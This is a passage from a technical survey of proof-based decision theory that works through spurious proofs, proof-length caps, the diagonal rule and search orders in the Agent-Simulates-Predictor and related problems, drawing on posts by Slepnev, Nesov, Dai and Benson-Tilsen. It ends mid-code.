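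A reader made a related argument in the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, claiming that if the predictor could prove "A()=1" within N, the agent could prove it too. Slepnev answered that the predictor has the stronger formal system, so a statement with a short proof there may have only a long one in the agent's system. This difference may prevent the agent from proving its own action, but the agent can still learn what is in the box, because it can check that a string is a proof from the predictor's axioms without accepting those axioms.

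Slepnev also pointed out that his 2011 post contained a rigorous proof that this kind of agent fails, and suggested finding an algorithm that searches for statements of another form. His proof assumes that M is large enough to simulate the predictor, so it does not rule out a self-referential proof for an agent with a lower cap. The predictor would still have to prove within N that the agent finds nothing better for taking both boxes, and the sketch does not prove that step.

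### One agent, two problems

An agent whose cap solves ASP has to use the same cap on other problems. Suppose it must choose between a cheque for $100 and an envelope that contains $200 if a certain program returns 1, and nothing otherwise. The program runs for a million steps, which takes an ordinary computer about a thousandth of a second, and then returns 1. If there is no shortcut, the intended proof that the envelope pays $200 has to record every state of the run, which takes 50 million symbols at 50 symbols per state. An agent with M = 9,996 finds the proof for the cheque but not the one for the envelope, so it takes the $100.

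Raising M to 50 million lets the agent find the $200, but in ASP the record of its search would have more than 10^50,000,000 symbols, far more than an N of 10^10,000 allows. The predictor might still have a shorter proof of "A()=1", so these two problems do not quite show that no single bound can work.

No fixed M lets the agent solve both ASP and a harder version of the envelope problem by the intended proofs. Let K be a proof length that is enough for the agent to check any proof of N symbols and work out what both boxes then pay. If M is at least K, the large box in ASP stays empty and the agent gets at most $1,000. Now let the envelope contain $200 if B() returns 2, where B() is the earlier program that searches for a proof of "B()=2" and fails, here with K as its length bound. B() returns 2, but no proof of this fits within K symbols, so an agent with M below K cannot find the intended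 proof for the envelope.

A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* had already noted the weakness that the envelope example relies on. He doubted anyone could construct a world where the agent intuitively fails to optimise, except by making the world so complicated that the proofs become too long. When the cap is low enough for ASP, a thousandth of a second of computation is enough to make them too long.

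Choosing a new cap for each problem would avoid the conflict, but the designer would have to know N. If N fell from 10^10,000 to 10^9,500, the cap in the example would have to fall from 9,996 to 9,496. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* objects to proof limits for this reason, calling the limit a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program alone. In 2010, Slepnev wanted an agent that does well in many different worlds without knowing in advance what they look like. In ASP, N appears in the predictor's code, but an agent that set its own cap from that code would first have to recognise that the code contained this kind of predictor. A designer who already knew the predictor was there could write the one-line program that returns 1.

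### The number game

The number-writing game shows that a cap can also leave the agent worse off. In the game, the human writes 9, and the agent simulates him and settles for 1. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the human almost gets a "first mover advantage" because he can't predict the agent in detail, and they find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

Let H() be a program that returns the human's number. The world program is then:

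```
def U():
    return A() if A() + H() <= 10 else 0
```

With a large M, the agent proves that H() returns 9 and can work out the payoff of every number. If a cap prevents this, the agent knows only that H() returns a whole number from 0 to 10.

| Agent's number | Proven payoff if the agent can simulate the human | Proven payoff if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $1 | None, since the payoff could be $1 or $0 |
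| 2 to 10 | $0 | None, since the payoff could be the number written or $0 |

The capped agent has only one proven payoff, so it writes 0. The human still writes 9 and gets $9, while the agent gets nothing instead of $1. A human who understood the capped agent could do better by writing 10.

In ASP, a capped agent can succeed because the contents of the box depend on what the predictor proves about the agent's choice. Here, the human has not studied the agent's code and is relying on its reputation, so the human's number does not depend on the agent's in that way. If the agent could prove that writing 5 implies that the human writes 5, it could get $5 as the capped agent succeeds in ASP.

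*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* examines a smaller game in which the numbers may add up to at most 3. The players in effect choose between 1, which counts as cooperating, and 2, which counts as defecting. Let p be the probability that the agent predicts the human correctly and then chooses its best reply. If the human writes 2, he gets $2 when the agent is right and nothing when it is wrong, for an average of 2p dollars. If he writes 1, he gets $1 either way. Writing 2 is therefore better only if p is more than one half, so he has a reason to cooperate if the agent is less accurate than that.

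That calculation assumes an agent that acts on its predictions even when they may be wrong, but a proof-based agent with a cap doesn't guess. If each player can write only 1 or 2, the capped agent can prove that writing 1 pays $1 whatever the human does, so it writes 1. A human who knows this writes 2, which gives the same result as if the agent had simulated him.

Readers of the post compared the game to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One said that a rock resting on the accelerator can beat any intelligent driver, but added that making yourself less intelligent for this advantage has the same problems as other ways of committing in advance. The other player has to know about the commitment and respond to it. If the human in the number game has heard only that the agent predicts well, he will write 9 whether or not the agent has a cap,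 and the agent needs its simulation to find the reply that earns $1.

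## Acting against any proof of one's own action

With a fixed cap, the designer must choose M, and the right choice differs from problem to problem. In December 2011, Slepnev and Nesov removed the limit in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which describes an agent that can use proofs of any length. Spurious proofs then become a danger again, because a search for an action's payoff may stop at one before it reaches the intended proof. The agent therefore follows the diagonal rule: if it proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action at once.

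The diagonal rule is named after a classic argument about prediction, which *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) uses to introduce the rule. Suppose a program could predict whether any given program ever stops. Another program could run this predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so no such predictor exists. Similarly, an agent following the diagonal rule acts against any proof of its own action that it finds in its proof system.

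### The rule with a halting oracle

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that says whether any ordinary program ever stops. The agent asks it about programs that look for a proof of a given statement and stop when they find one. The answer tells the agent whether the statement has a proof of any length. The agent then works as follows:

1. For each action a, ask whether the system proves "A()≠a". If it does, return a.
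2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that the system proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, both intended statements follow from the code of U(). Suppose the system also proved a second payoff for taking one box, such as "A()=1 implies U()=42". U() cannot return both 42 and 1,000,000, so the system would prove "A()≠1". Step 1 would then make the agent return 1, so the system would have proved a false statement. A sound system therefore proves only the intended payoffs, and the agent takes one box.

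The rule also blocks the Löbian argument about the $5 and $10 bills. That argument supposes a proof that taking the $10 pays nothing, and concludes that the agent takes the $5. But the system also proves that taking the $10 pays $10, and from the two statements together it proves "A()≠10". Under the diagonal rule, the agent takes any bill that the system proves it leaves, so the supposed proof no longer implies that the agent takes the $5.

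If the system is sound, step 1 never finds a proof, but including it in the code guarantees that no proof of "A()≠a" exists at any length, for either action. Although "A()=1" is true, the system cannot prove it either, because "A()≠2" would follow.

Simulation gives a proof of what any ordinary halting program does, but not of what this agent does, because the agent's run depends on the oracle's answers. The agent gets past step 1 only when the oracle reports that certain statements have no proof, and the system cannot confirm such a report. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that any statement lacks a proof would prove the system's own consistency. Standard set theory, a stronger system, proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, so it can prove that an agent using Peano arithmetic takes one box.

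Slepnev first wrote that an agent acting against a proof of its own action would make the proof system inconsistent, and a reader corrected "inconsistent" to "unsound". If an ordinary program returns 1, the system can prove "A()=1" by simulating the program, which would contradict a proof of "A()≠1". The oracle agent's run has no such proof, so the system could prove the false theorem and still be consistent.

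No one can build this agent. Soares and Fallenstein excuse this because the model is meant to define what choosing the best policy means, not to be a practical algorithm. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) also objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its code. Benson-Tilsen also finds the rule hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. Under the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

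### The oracle agent in ASP

The oracle agent still loses in ASP. P() searches for proofs up to a finite length N without calling an oracle, so it is an ordinary program that halts. However large N is, the agent's system proves which value P() returns. The agent then takes both boxes and gets $1,000, as in Slepnev's original version of ASP. In the discussion under the 2011 post, one of the people working on the model admitted they had "no good story" for ASP.

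The diagonal rule does not help because the damaging theorem is about P(), not A(). *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* generalizes this objection. It describes an agent that pictures the number 5 or 10 just before choosing that bill, and at no other time. A brain scan might make it possible to prove that the agent will picture 5 without first proving what it will choose. Assuming that it chooses 10 then implies that it pictures both numbers, and any payoff follows from this contradiction. In the post's second example, a perfect predictor's verdict replaces the mental picture.

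The objection is too strong as stated. If assuming "A()=10" leads to a contradiction, the system has proved "A()≠10", and the diagonal rule applies. A sound system therefore cannot prove both that the agent pictures only 5 and that choosing 10 would mean picturing 10. But it can prove the first without proving the second. This happens in ASP, where the system proves "P()=2" and so cannot also prove "A()=1 implies P()=1", the statement that would give the agent a reason to take one box.

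### A guard up to a set length

Nesov had worked out the diagonal rule by April 2011, before anyone introduced an oracle: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Without an oracle, A() is an ordinary program, and a proof of its action exists. The rule can at most keep the agent from reaching such a proof before it decides.

For this purpose Nesov gives the agent a preliminary search up to a set limit. He measures the limit in steps of the search. As the search lists proofs in order of length, a length serves equally well. Call it the guarded length, G:

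```
def A():
    for a in (1, 2):
        if a proof of length G or less proves "A()≠a": return a
    list proofs in order of length until each action has a payoff
    return the action with the highest proven payoff
```

Let L be the length of the longer of the two intended proofs, so that the agent decides by the time its search reaches length L. Setting G equal to L prevents the agent from proving "A()≠a" before it decides, but does not exclude every spurious payoff. A spurious statement about an action, together with the intended statement about the same action, gives a proof of "A()≠a" that is a little longer than the proofs of the two statements combined. G has to be slightly more than 2L to catch that proof.

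Suppose that L is 5,000 symbols and that drawing a conclusion from proofs already written takes at most 200 more. Then G should be 5,000 + 5,000 + 200 = 10,200. If the system is sound, the guard has these effects in the ordinary Newcomb's problem:

| Statement | Shortest proof in the agent's system |
|---|---|
| A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000 | At most 5,000 symbols |
| A()=2 implies U()=1,000 | At most 5,000 symbols |
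| A()=1 implies U()=0, or any other wrong payoff | More than 5,000 symbols |
| A()≠2 | More than 10,200 symbols |
| A()=1 | More than 10,000 symbols |

The last two statements are true and have proofs by simulation, but these are far longer than G. The third row is the useful one because it ensures that the agent does not encounter a wrong payoff before it has found both intended proofs.

The designer has to know L to use this method. A reader pointed out that G is part of the agent's code, so raising G may lengthen proofs about the agent, and L may grow as a result. Nesov agreed that this could happen and said the method needs an upper bound on L that still holds once the agent contains a guard of about 2L. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, L stays fixed because the intended proofs don't depend on the contents of A(), but in ASP they have to describe how the predictor reasons about A(),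 including the guard. Slepnev later designed a search that sets its own guarded length from the proofs it finds.

### Nesov's plan for ASP

The guard makes statements such as "A()=1" hard to prove but does not make conditional statements harder to prove. This matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can benefit from being predictable. An agent can still prove that if it cooperates, the other player will too, which is enough to justify cooperating.

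Nesov wanted the same pattern in ASP, where the agent goes wrong because it knows the verdict outright. He proposed that the agent guard the verdict as well as its own action. The plan runs as follows:

1. The agent looks for a proof of "P()=1" up to length G. If it finds one, it takes both boxes.
2. If it finds none, it looks for a proof of "A()=1 implies P()=1". From this it follows that taking one box pays $1,000,000.
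3. When it finds that proof it takes one box, long before it reaches length M.
4. The predictor is dealing with an agent that decides quickly, and proves "A()=1" within N. It fills the large box.

Step 1 never leads the agent to take both boxes if both proof systems are sound. P() returns 1 only when the predictor has proved "A()=1". If the agent had found a proof of "P()=1" of length at most G, it would have taken both boxes, and the predictor would have proved something false. The agent therefore has no such proof, although a longer one exists.

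The argument works only for "P()=1", because "P()=2" just means that the predictor's search failed, which doesn't guarantee anything about the agent. An agent that proved "P()=2" and took one box anyway would get nothing, as did the program that does the opposite of P()'s verdict. The guard also relies on the box being empty by default, because otherwise "P()=1" would not guarantee that the agent takes one box.

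### Does the agent find the verdict anyway?

In the comments, Slepnev asked whether the predictor would expect the agent to take both boxes, since the agent does so if it learns that the predictor expects it to take one. Nesov answered that the predictor is supposed to return 1, but the agent is not supposed to learn this within the guarded length. The agent should learn only that the predictor returns 1 if it takes one box.

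Neither Slepnev nor Wei Dai could follow this answer, and Dai restated the difficulty. If P() returns 1, that fact can be proved by simulation, and the proof's length is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that lists every proof up to a sufficient length must find this one. Dai did not see how the diagonal rule could prevent this, except by making the predictor return a value other than 1.

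Nesov replied that the agent never gets that far because it decides early, when it finds the conditional proof. The guarded length is very small compared with what the agent could search if it continued. An early decision might also be simple enough for a weak predictor to foresee.

Dai's objection is correct for Slepnev's 2010 agent, which lists every proof up to M before it compares payoffs. Adding a guard to that agent would not fix the problem. The reply describes an agent with a different stopping rule, for which M is only an upper limit on the proof search.

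The danger also begins at a much shorter proof length than Dai assumed, because the agent can check the predictor's proof instead of simulating its search. Suppose the predictor's proof has 4,000 symbols and checking a proof of k symbols takes a proof of k² symbols. The agent can then learn the verdict from a proof of 16 million symbols, however long the full simulation would be. An agent that decides at 10,200 symbols stops far too early to find the verdict, but one that continues to 20 million finds it.

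### What the plan needs

The plan works only if the proof of "A()=1 implies P()=1" is short enough for the agent to find before it can check the predictor's proof. The guard G must also last until the agent decides but end before that check. If G included the check, the large box would stay empty, as it does for a capped agent with room for the check. The designer therefore has to choose G from a range whose upper end depends on how the predictor reasons about an agent that contains G.

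The discussion under *A model of UDT without proof limits* about whether the agent can match the predictor's proof is also relevant to this plan. If the agent and predictor share a proof system, the guard on the agent's own action rules out any proof of "A()=1" much shorter than G, so the predictor needs either a longer proof or its extra axiom.

The stopping rule raises a harder problem. To decide early, the agent has to act on the payoff of taking one box before it knows the payoff of taking both, since a search for the second payoff could reach the verdict first. But an agent that acts on the first payoff it proves would do badly in other problems. Offered the cheque for $100 or the envelope with $200, it would take the cheque whenever the proof about the cheque was shorter. Nesov said that his post did not propose a complete decision algorithm, and it gives no stopping rule that would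 suit both problems.

Even for an agent built to stop at the right point, we still have to show that the conditional proof exists. The argument is fairly easy to sketch for one kind of predictor. Let C be the statement "A()=1 implies P()=1", and let N be large enough to fit a full record of the agent's run up to length G. Suppose the agent takes one box as soon as it finds a proof of C.

1. Suppose that C has a proof of length G or less. Then the agent decides by the time it reaches that proof.
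2. If it returns 1, the record of its run fits within N. The predictor finds this record and returns 1, so C is true.
3. If it returns 2, "A()=1" is false, so C is true in this case as well.
4. The system can carry out these steps itself. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, C then has a proof within G, provided that G is large enough.

The agent finds the proof of C and takes one box, and the predictor fills the large box. N must be exponentially larger than G, just as it had to be exponentially larger than the capped agent's cap, but M can now be arbitrarily large.

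A predictor with a smaller N has to prove "A()=1" without writing out the agent's run, by proving that neither guard finds anything. Its extra axiom, that the agent's system is consistent, lets it prove this for the guard on the agent's own action. If the agent proved "A()≠a" and then did a, the agent's system would also prove "A()=a" by simulation, and would be inconsistent.

The guard on the verdict is more awkward. If the agent proved "P()=1" and took both boxes, the predictor's proof system would be inconsistent, because it would have proofs of both "A()=1" and "A()=2". That system has no axiom that excludes this and cannot prove its own consistency. Even a proof of a bounded version of that consistency statement would have to fit within N.

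Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to make unpredictable, an objection he thought might defeat the approach. Nesov suggested that it might make all sorts of facts unpredictable, as long as they stayed predictable on an assumption about its own action. He thought this combination of unpredictability and conditional predictability might be what it means to control an event.

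But an agent cannot apply the rule to every fact. Suppose it resolves to take the cheque if it proves that the envelope contains $200. The envelope's contents do not depend on its choice, so the agent can still find the proof, and it then takes the cheque and loses $100. The rule is safe for "P()=1" only because a verdict of 1 guarantees what the agent does. To apply the rule correctly, the agent has to recognise that guarantee in the code of U(), where nothing marks P() as a predictor.

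Nesov wrote that the plan "seems" to put the two players on an equal footing. The first open problem on his list is to formalise the plan and prove that the predictor and the agent both settle on one box. The discussion under his post contains no such proof, and nobody appears to have published one since.

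## Choosing the order in which proofs are searched

Nesov's plan for ASP works only if the agent finds the right proof first and stops there. Search order makes no difference to Slepnev's 2010 agent, which collects every payoff it can prove with proofs of length up to M before comparing them. Order does matter for an agent that acts on the first proof to pass some test, and several proposals aim to order the search so that such an agent finds the intended proofs before spurious ones.

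### Shortest proof first, or highest payoff first

An agent can search proofs from shortest to longest and stop at the first that gives it a good reason to act. Proving the payoff of one action is not enough, since the agent would then take the $100 cheque without looking into the envelope, so the proof must also compare that action with the alternatives. In March 2012, Slepnev used what we will call best-action statements, which combine "A()=a implies U()=u" with the claim that U() returns at most u if the agent does anything other than a. A shortest-first agent returns a as soon as it finds a proof of such a statement.

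The other option is to go through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest, with a separate search for each:

```
def A():
    for u in payoffs, from highest to lowest:
        for a in actions:
            if a proof of length M or less proves "A()=a implies U()=u": return a
    return the default action
```

With the $5 and $10 bills, the agent's first pass is a search for a proof that some action pays $10. The agent finds the intended proof for the $10 bill and takes that bill. A spurious proof that the $10 bill pays nothing could turn up only in a later pass, which never runs. Overstated payoffs are also harmless, for the same reason as with the 2010 agent.

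Except in ties, this agent makes the same choice as the 2010 agent, because the first pass to succeed is the one for the highest provable payoff. But separate passes make the agent easier to analyse. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* numbers the outcomes from best to worst and argues that the agent either stops at a given action-outcome pair or has already stopped at an earlier one.

Each pass has to end before the next begins, so a payoff-first agent needs either a length bound or an oracle. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* notes that after a failed pass, later searches cannot assume that the systems used in earlier ones are consistent, and in some problems this prevents the agent from proving what it needs. The post describes a variant that adds a consistency axiom for each new search.

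An agent that searches proofs from shortest to longest does not need a list of payoffs, and it does not need a bound on proof length if a suitable proof exists. But its choice depends entirely on which suitable proof is shortest.

### Does a shorter proof mean a better reason?

Searching by length would be easy to justify if intended proofs were reliably shorter than spurious ones. In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader proposed treating a conditional "P implies Q" as silly if "not P" or "Q" had a shorter proof than the conditional. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. A guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the exact order in which the system lists its proofs, and he had no idea how to reason formally about that.

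The test doesn't help in ASP either. It rejects "A()=1 implies P()=2", whose obvious proof adds a line to a proof of "P()=2". But the agent compares payoffs, and "A()=1 implies U()=0" passes the test because "U()=0" is false, so it has no proof, and any proof of "A()≠1" is about as long as M or longer.

Scott Garrabrant's later conjecture, from a MIRI workshop, compares the proof lengths of two conditionals instead. If "P implies Q" has a much shorter proof than "P implies not Q", then Q is a legitimate consequence of supposing P. He didn't define "legitimate" but gave examples. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, an empty box is a legitimate consequence of taking both boxes, whether or not the agent takes both. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false, but after many failed attempts to refute it, they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture".

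One comment on the conjecture related it to ASP. An agent reasoning about itself may be unable to find the longer proof before it acts, so proof length might correspond to what a bounded predictor can establish about the agent. In ASP, we want "the agent takes one box" to imply "the predictor expects one box", which requires a short proof of "A()=1 implies P()=1". The commenter added that such a proof does not come automatically, because the agent has to reason in a way that the predictor can follow.

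The proof system of Slepnev's 2011 agent can prove by simulation that P() returns 2, so a short proof of "A()=1 implies P()=1" would give a proof of "A()≠1" within M. A sound system has neither proof, because the agent would respond to a proof of "A()≠1" by returning 1, just as in the 2010 problem. If M is far greater than the length of the simulation, "A()=1 implies P()=2" therefore has a shorter proof than "A()=1 implies P()=1". Under Garrabrant's conjecture, an empty box would then be the legitimate consequence of taking only that box, and this conclusion costs the agent $999,000.

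### A short proof of the wrong consequence

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes the conjecture without a predictor. Its agent chooses between a safe action that pays $5 and a gamble that pays $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it is not. The agent gambles if Peano arithmetic proves "A()=gamble implies U()=10", and otherwise plays safe. Peano arithmetic can then reason as follows:

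1. Suppose that the agent gambles. Its search must have succeeded, so Peano arithmetic proves "A()=gamble implies U()=10".
2. Peano arithmetic can verify that successful search, so it also proves "A()=gamble", and hence "U()=10".
3. The gamble pays $10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic is then inconsistent, and the gamble pays nothing.

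Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A()=gamble implies U()=0", and it does not prove that the gamble pays anything else. The agent plays safe and gets $5. Yet Peano arithmetic is consistent, so intuitively the gamble would have paid $10.

The difference in length remains if the agent searches only proofs of length up to n. The length of the proof that the gamble pays nothing grows only with the logarithm of n, roughly the number of digits in n. A proof that the gamble pays $10 must be longer than n, because the agent would gamble if it found one within the bound. Such a proof exists, since a full record of the agent's run shows that it does not gamble, which makes the conditional "if the agent gambles, it gets $10" true.

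The post traces the error to the first step, which infers from the agent's action that its search succeeded. This inference is logically valid, but it runs from effect to cause. In causal models, asking what would happen if a variable took another value means cutting its links to its causes and keeping those to its effects. The post concludes that logic does not yet have a good equivalent of this operation. One commenter slightly defended the short proof as the reasoning of an agent that believes its free choice would make arithmetic inconsistent, but mostly did not accept it.

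*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the conjecture by scoring statements on the relative lengths of their proofs and disproofs. It starts from premises that contradict each other, in this case that the agent gambles and that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A payoff of $10 follows in a few lines from the world program's code, whereas a payoff of $0 requires a proof of Gödel's theorem, so the $10 gets the higher score. The idea is that someone can reason sensibly from a false premise if it takes a long proof to reach the contradiction. A mathematician could say a fair amount about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is so long. But an update to the post reports a counterexample to this version too. The post makes no claim about what an agent would do if it based its decisions on the scores.

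*Counterfactual Induction* builds the same idea into a variant of logical induction that gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but it has to replace ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of valuation.

### A proof that makes itself true

A short proof can also lead the agent to the wrong action. The example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* uses three programs. U() pays $5 for one action and $10 for the other, A() checks a proof it receives, and Q() supplies the proof. With the actions named after the bills, they are:

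```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 5 else 10

def A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof of a best-action statement about A(Q()):
        return the action a in that statement
    else: decide some other way

def Q():
    list all proofs until one proves X
    return that proof
```

X is the best-action statement for the $5 bill: "A(Q())=5 implies U()=5, and A(Q())≠5 implies U()≤5". Slepnev needs the short expression Q() so that the proof can refer to itself without quoting itself, because a proof cannot contain both a complete copy of itself and the argument about it.

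Nothing in the code of U() suggests that X should be true, since the other action pays $10. The proof comes from Löb's theorem, by the same route as the earlier argument about the bills:

1. Suppose that X has a proof. Then Q() finds one and passes it to A().
2. A() confirms that the proof is valid and returns 5.
3. U() returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is also true, because its antecedent, "A(Q())≠5", is false.
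4. The system can carry out these steps, so it proves "if X is provable then X". By Löb's theorem, it proves X.
5. Q() therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes the $5.

The proof is valid, and A() is right to accept it. The problem is how Q() selects proofs, because it skips every proof that the $10 is better.

Q() is malicious by design, but Slepnev warns that a badly behaved searcher could arise by accident. Suppose U() runs a long computation before it returns 10. The intended proof that the $10 is best has to follow that computation, while the spurious proof needs only what U() does when the agent takes the $5. With a million-step computation like the one in the envelope example, the intended proof grows by 50 million symbols and the spurious one stays about the same length.

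An agent might reasonably start with the action that looks easier to reason about, searching for a proof that the $5 is best and considering the $10 only if that search fails. This first search does what Q() does. If X has a proof within the search limit, the agent finds a proof that the $5 is best and takes the $5, which makes X true. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, X has such a proof if the limit is large enough, so the agent never considers the $10.

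The same spurious proof can also lead to the right action. If the long computation returns 0 instead of 10, the $5 is the better choice, but the agent may take it because of a proof that ignores the computation. Its success would then be no evidence that it had compared the two actions properly.

A payoff-first agent is safer here because it looks for a proof of the $10 payoff first. M must still be large enough for the intended proof, including its extra 50 million symbols. If M is smaller, the agent's first pass fails, and in a later pass it proves that taking the $5 bill pays $5.

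### Can a plain shortest-first search fall into the trap?

An agent that lists all proofs by length, without favouring either action, is harder to trap. In the comments on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a reader asked whether someone could write a world program that made such an agent find a chosen spurious proof first, and Slepnev did not know.

Another reader made several attempts, most of which have the world program search for proofs up to a very large length and adjust the payoffs according to what it finds, so that any proof favouring the better action has to be very long. Slepnev objected that the agent might find a different proof earlier. To apply Löb's theorem, the system has to prove that if X is provable then X is true, and this no longer follows from the code if the agent could stop before it reaches the proof of X. In the Löbian arguments for cooperation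 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each program searches for proofs of a single statement, so a proof of some other statement can't stop the search early.

The reader tried to exclude earlier proofs by assuming that the proof system is sound. Slepnev answered that the agent's system cannot use that assumption, because soundness implies consistency. In another version, the world program finds the proof it is looking for whatever agent it faces. The reader recognised that the $10 is then never on offer, so the agent makes no mistake. A last attempt gave the world program stronger axioms, but Slepnev found a gap in that argument too, and the discussion ended without an answer.

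### Benson-Tilsen's agents that know their search order

Benson-Tilsen marks the steps in the Löbian argument for the $5 that assume the agent will find a certain proof because one exists. These steps do not always hold. If they did, the same argument would also show that the agent takes the $10, and the system would contradict itself. They hold only if the agent knows that a proof that the $10 pays nothing, if one exists, comes before any proof that it pays something else.

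In his 2014 report, agents have this knowledge. Each agent has a halting oracle and, for each action, a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order. For each action in turn, the agent uses the oracle to check the payoffs one at a time and records the first one that the system can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action. The true payoff of each action depends only on the action, and the system can always prove that payoff.

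For any action, the agent can record only the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. To record any other payoff, it would need a proof of that payoff. Together with the proof of the true payoff, this would prove that the agent does not take the action. Every payoff for the action would then be provable, including the first on the list, so the agent would have stopped at that one.

The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff it tries for each action. Benson-Tilsen uses these to compare actions in pairs. Leaving ties aside, action b dominates action a if b's true payoff and b's first-tried payoff are both higher than a's first-tried payoff. Action b defeats a if b dominates a, or if b has the higher true payoff and a does not dominate b. If we go through the actions once and keep the winner of each comparison, the last one left is the agent's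 choice.

For the two bills, with the $10 as the higher-numbered action, the results are:

| First payoff tried for the $5 bill | First payoff tried for the $10 bill | Payoffs recorded for the $5 and $10 bills | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 and 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 10 | $10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 and 10 | $10 |

In the first row, a proof that the agent leaves the $10 would make it record 0 for that bill and take the $5, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. In the second row, the agent records the spurious payoff for the $5 bill, so it makes the right choice for a bad reason. In the third row, a spurious proof that the agent leaves a bill would make it record 100 for that bill and then take a bill recorded at 100. A sound system has no such proof, so the agent records only the true payoffs.

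The third row has the same effect as the diagonal rule, and Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that no other arrangement always works. Suppose that, among the payoffs tried first for each action, the lowest belongs to action a and is below some payoff y that another action b could have. If b's payoff is y, then b dominates a, and the agent never takes a, whatever a's actual payoff is. A list is safe only if it begins, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any that could occur. A payoff-first search with an oracle meets this condition when there are finitely many payoffs, because it tries the highest one for every action before any lower one.

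Benson-Tilsen later wrote a post that, in his own words, "obsoletes that paper". It removes the fixed lists and covers any agent that chooses by asking the oracle which payoffs are provable, provided that the agent would halt on every set of answers it might get. His new method for predicting the agent starts by supposing that the system proves every action will not be taken, so that the oracle answers yes to every payoff:

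1. Work out which action the agent would take given those answers.
2. Change the answers for that action so that the oracle confirms only its true payoff.
3. Repeat with the new answers until the agent chooses an action it has already chosen. That is the action it really takes.

The agent in the table's first row records 5 and 0 from the first set of answers and takes the $5. Correcting the answers for the $5 changes nothing, so it takes the $5 again and the procedure stops. The procedure never uses the true payoff of the $10 bill, so the agent would have left that bill even if it had paid a million dollars. The agent in the third row first takes the $10, then the $5, and then the $10 again, so the procedure uses both true payoffs.

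The post generalises this point. If an agent settles on an action before the procedure has used the true payoff of every other action, someone can raise an unused payoff without changing what the agent does. An agent that makes the best choice in every simple world must therefore check each action in turn and take it if it finds a proof that it will not. If it finds no such proof for any action, it must take the action with the highest provable payoff. It can use only the payoffs of the actions already checked to choose which one to check next.

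Both results assume that the system can prove the true payoff of every action. According to the post, this may fail when other agents also have oracles, because the system cannot prove that their oracles don't answer yes to everything. The post also leaves open whether an agent that fails to halt on some possible answers could still do well, since it might never receive those answers.

### What the order can change in ASP

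The 2014 report assumes that any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. ASP violates this assumption, because a program that returns 1 at once gets $1,000,000, while a program that consults a remote digit of π also takes one box but gets nothing. But for a single oracle agent facing an empty box, the payoffs are fixed at $0 and $1,000, and the system can prove both. The order that Benson-Tilsen recommends ensures that the agent gets the larger payoff. His theorem cannot help the agent get the $1,000,000, because those payoffs already include the predictor's response to how the agent chooses.

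With a finite M, a payoff-first search starts with the most damaging payoff, $1,001,000, which is the highest in ASP and which the agent can get only by taking both boxes when the large one is full. If the predictor had a proof of "A()=1" and the agent had room to check it, the agent would find that payoff in its first pass and take both boxes. The large box therefore stays empty, as it does for a capped agent with the same room. The pass for $1,000,000 fails too, because if it succeeded the agent would take one box and the system would have proved a false payoff. If M is large enough for the agent to simulate the predictor, the pass for $1,000 succeeds and the agent takes both boxes. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* reports the same failure when the predictor's axioms are stronger than the agent's.

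Searching by length helps more, because the verdict takes a long proof. The best-action statement for one box is "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000, and A()=2 implies U()≤1,000,000". Suppose the agent found a proof of it at 10,000 symbols and stopped. A predictor with N large enough to fit a record of that short run would prove "A()=1" and fill the box, making the statement true. To prove the corresponding statements for both boxes, the agent must establish what is in the large box, which takes a far longer proof, 16 million symbols in the earlier example even when the box is full.

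Someone still has to show that the short proof exists. Slepnev's objection applies again to the argument from Löb's theorem, because a shortest-first agent might stop at another proof before reaching this one. Unless N is large enough to fit the full record of the run, the predictor would also have to rule out such an earlier proof with a shorter argument.

Even if the proof exists, it supports taking one box because the agent makes its conclusion true by acting on it, just as X supports taking the $5 bill. The proof's length therefore doesn't show whether the agent is wise to stop there. In ASP, an agent that keeps searching past the short proof will eventually find a valid proof of the verdict and, if it acts on that proof, take both boxes. In the version of the bills problem with the long computation, an agent that keeps searching past X finds the intended proof and gets an extra $5.

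## Limits that grow during the search, against a predictor with limited time

The designer of Nesov's guarded agent must choose the guarded length G in advance, but the right G depends on how long the intended proofs turn out to be. In March 2012, Slepnev described an agent with no such number in its code. It searches until it has proved a payoff for every action, then uses those proofs to work out how long its guard should be.

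### An agent that sets its own guard

```
def A():
    list proofs in order of length until each action has a proven payoff
    L = length of the longest of those proofs
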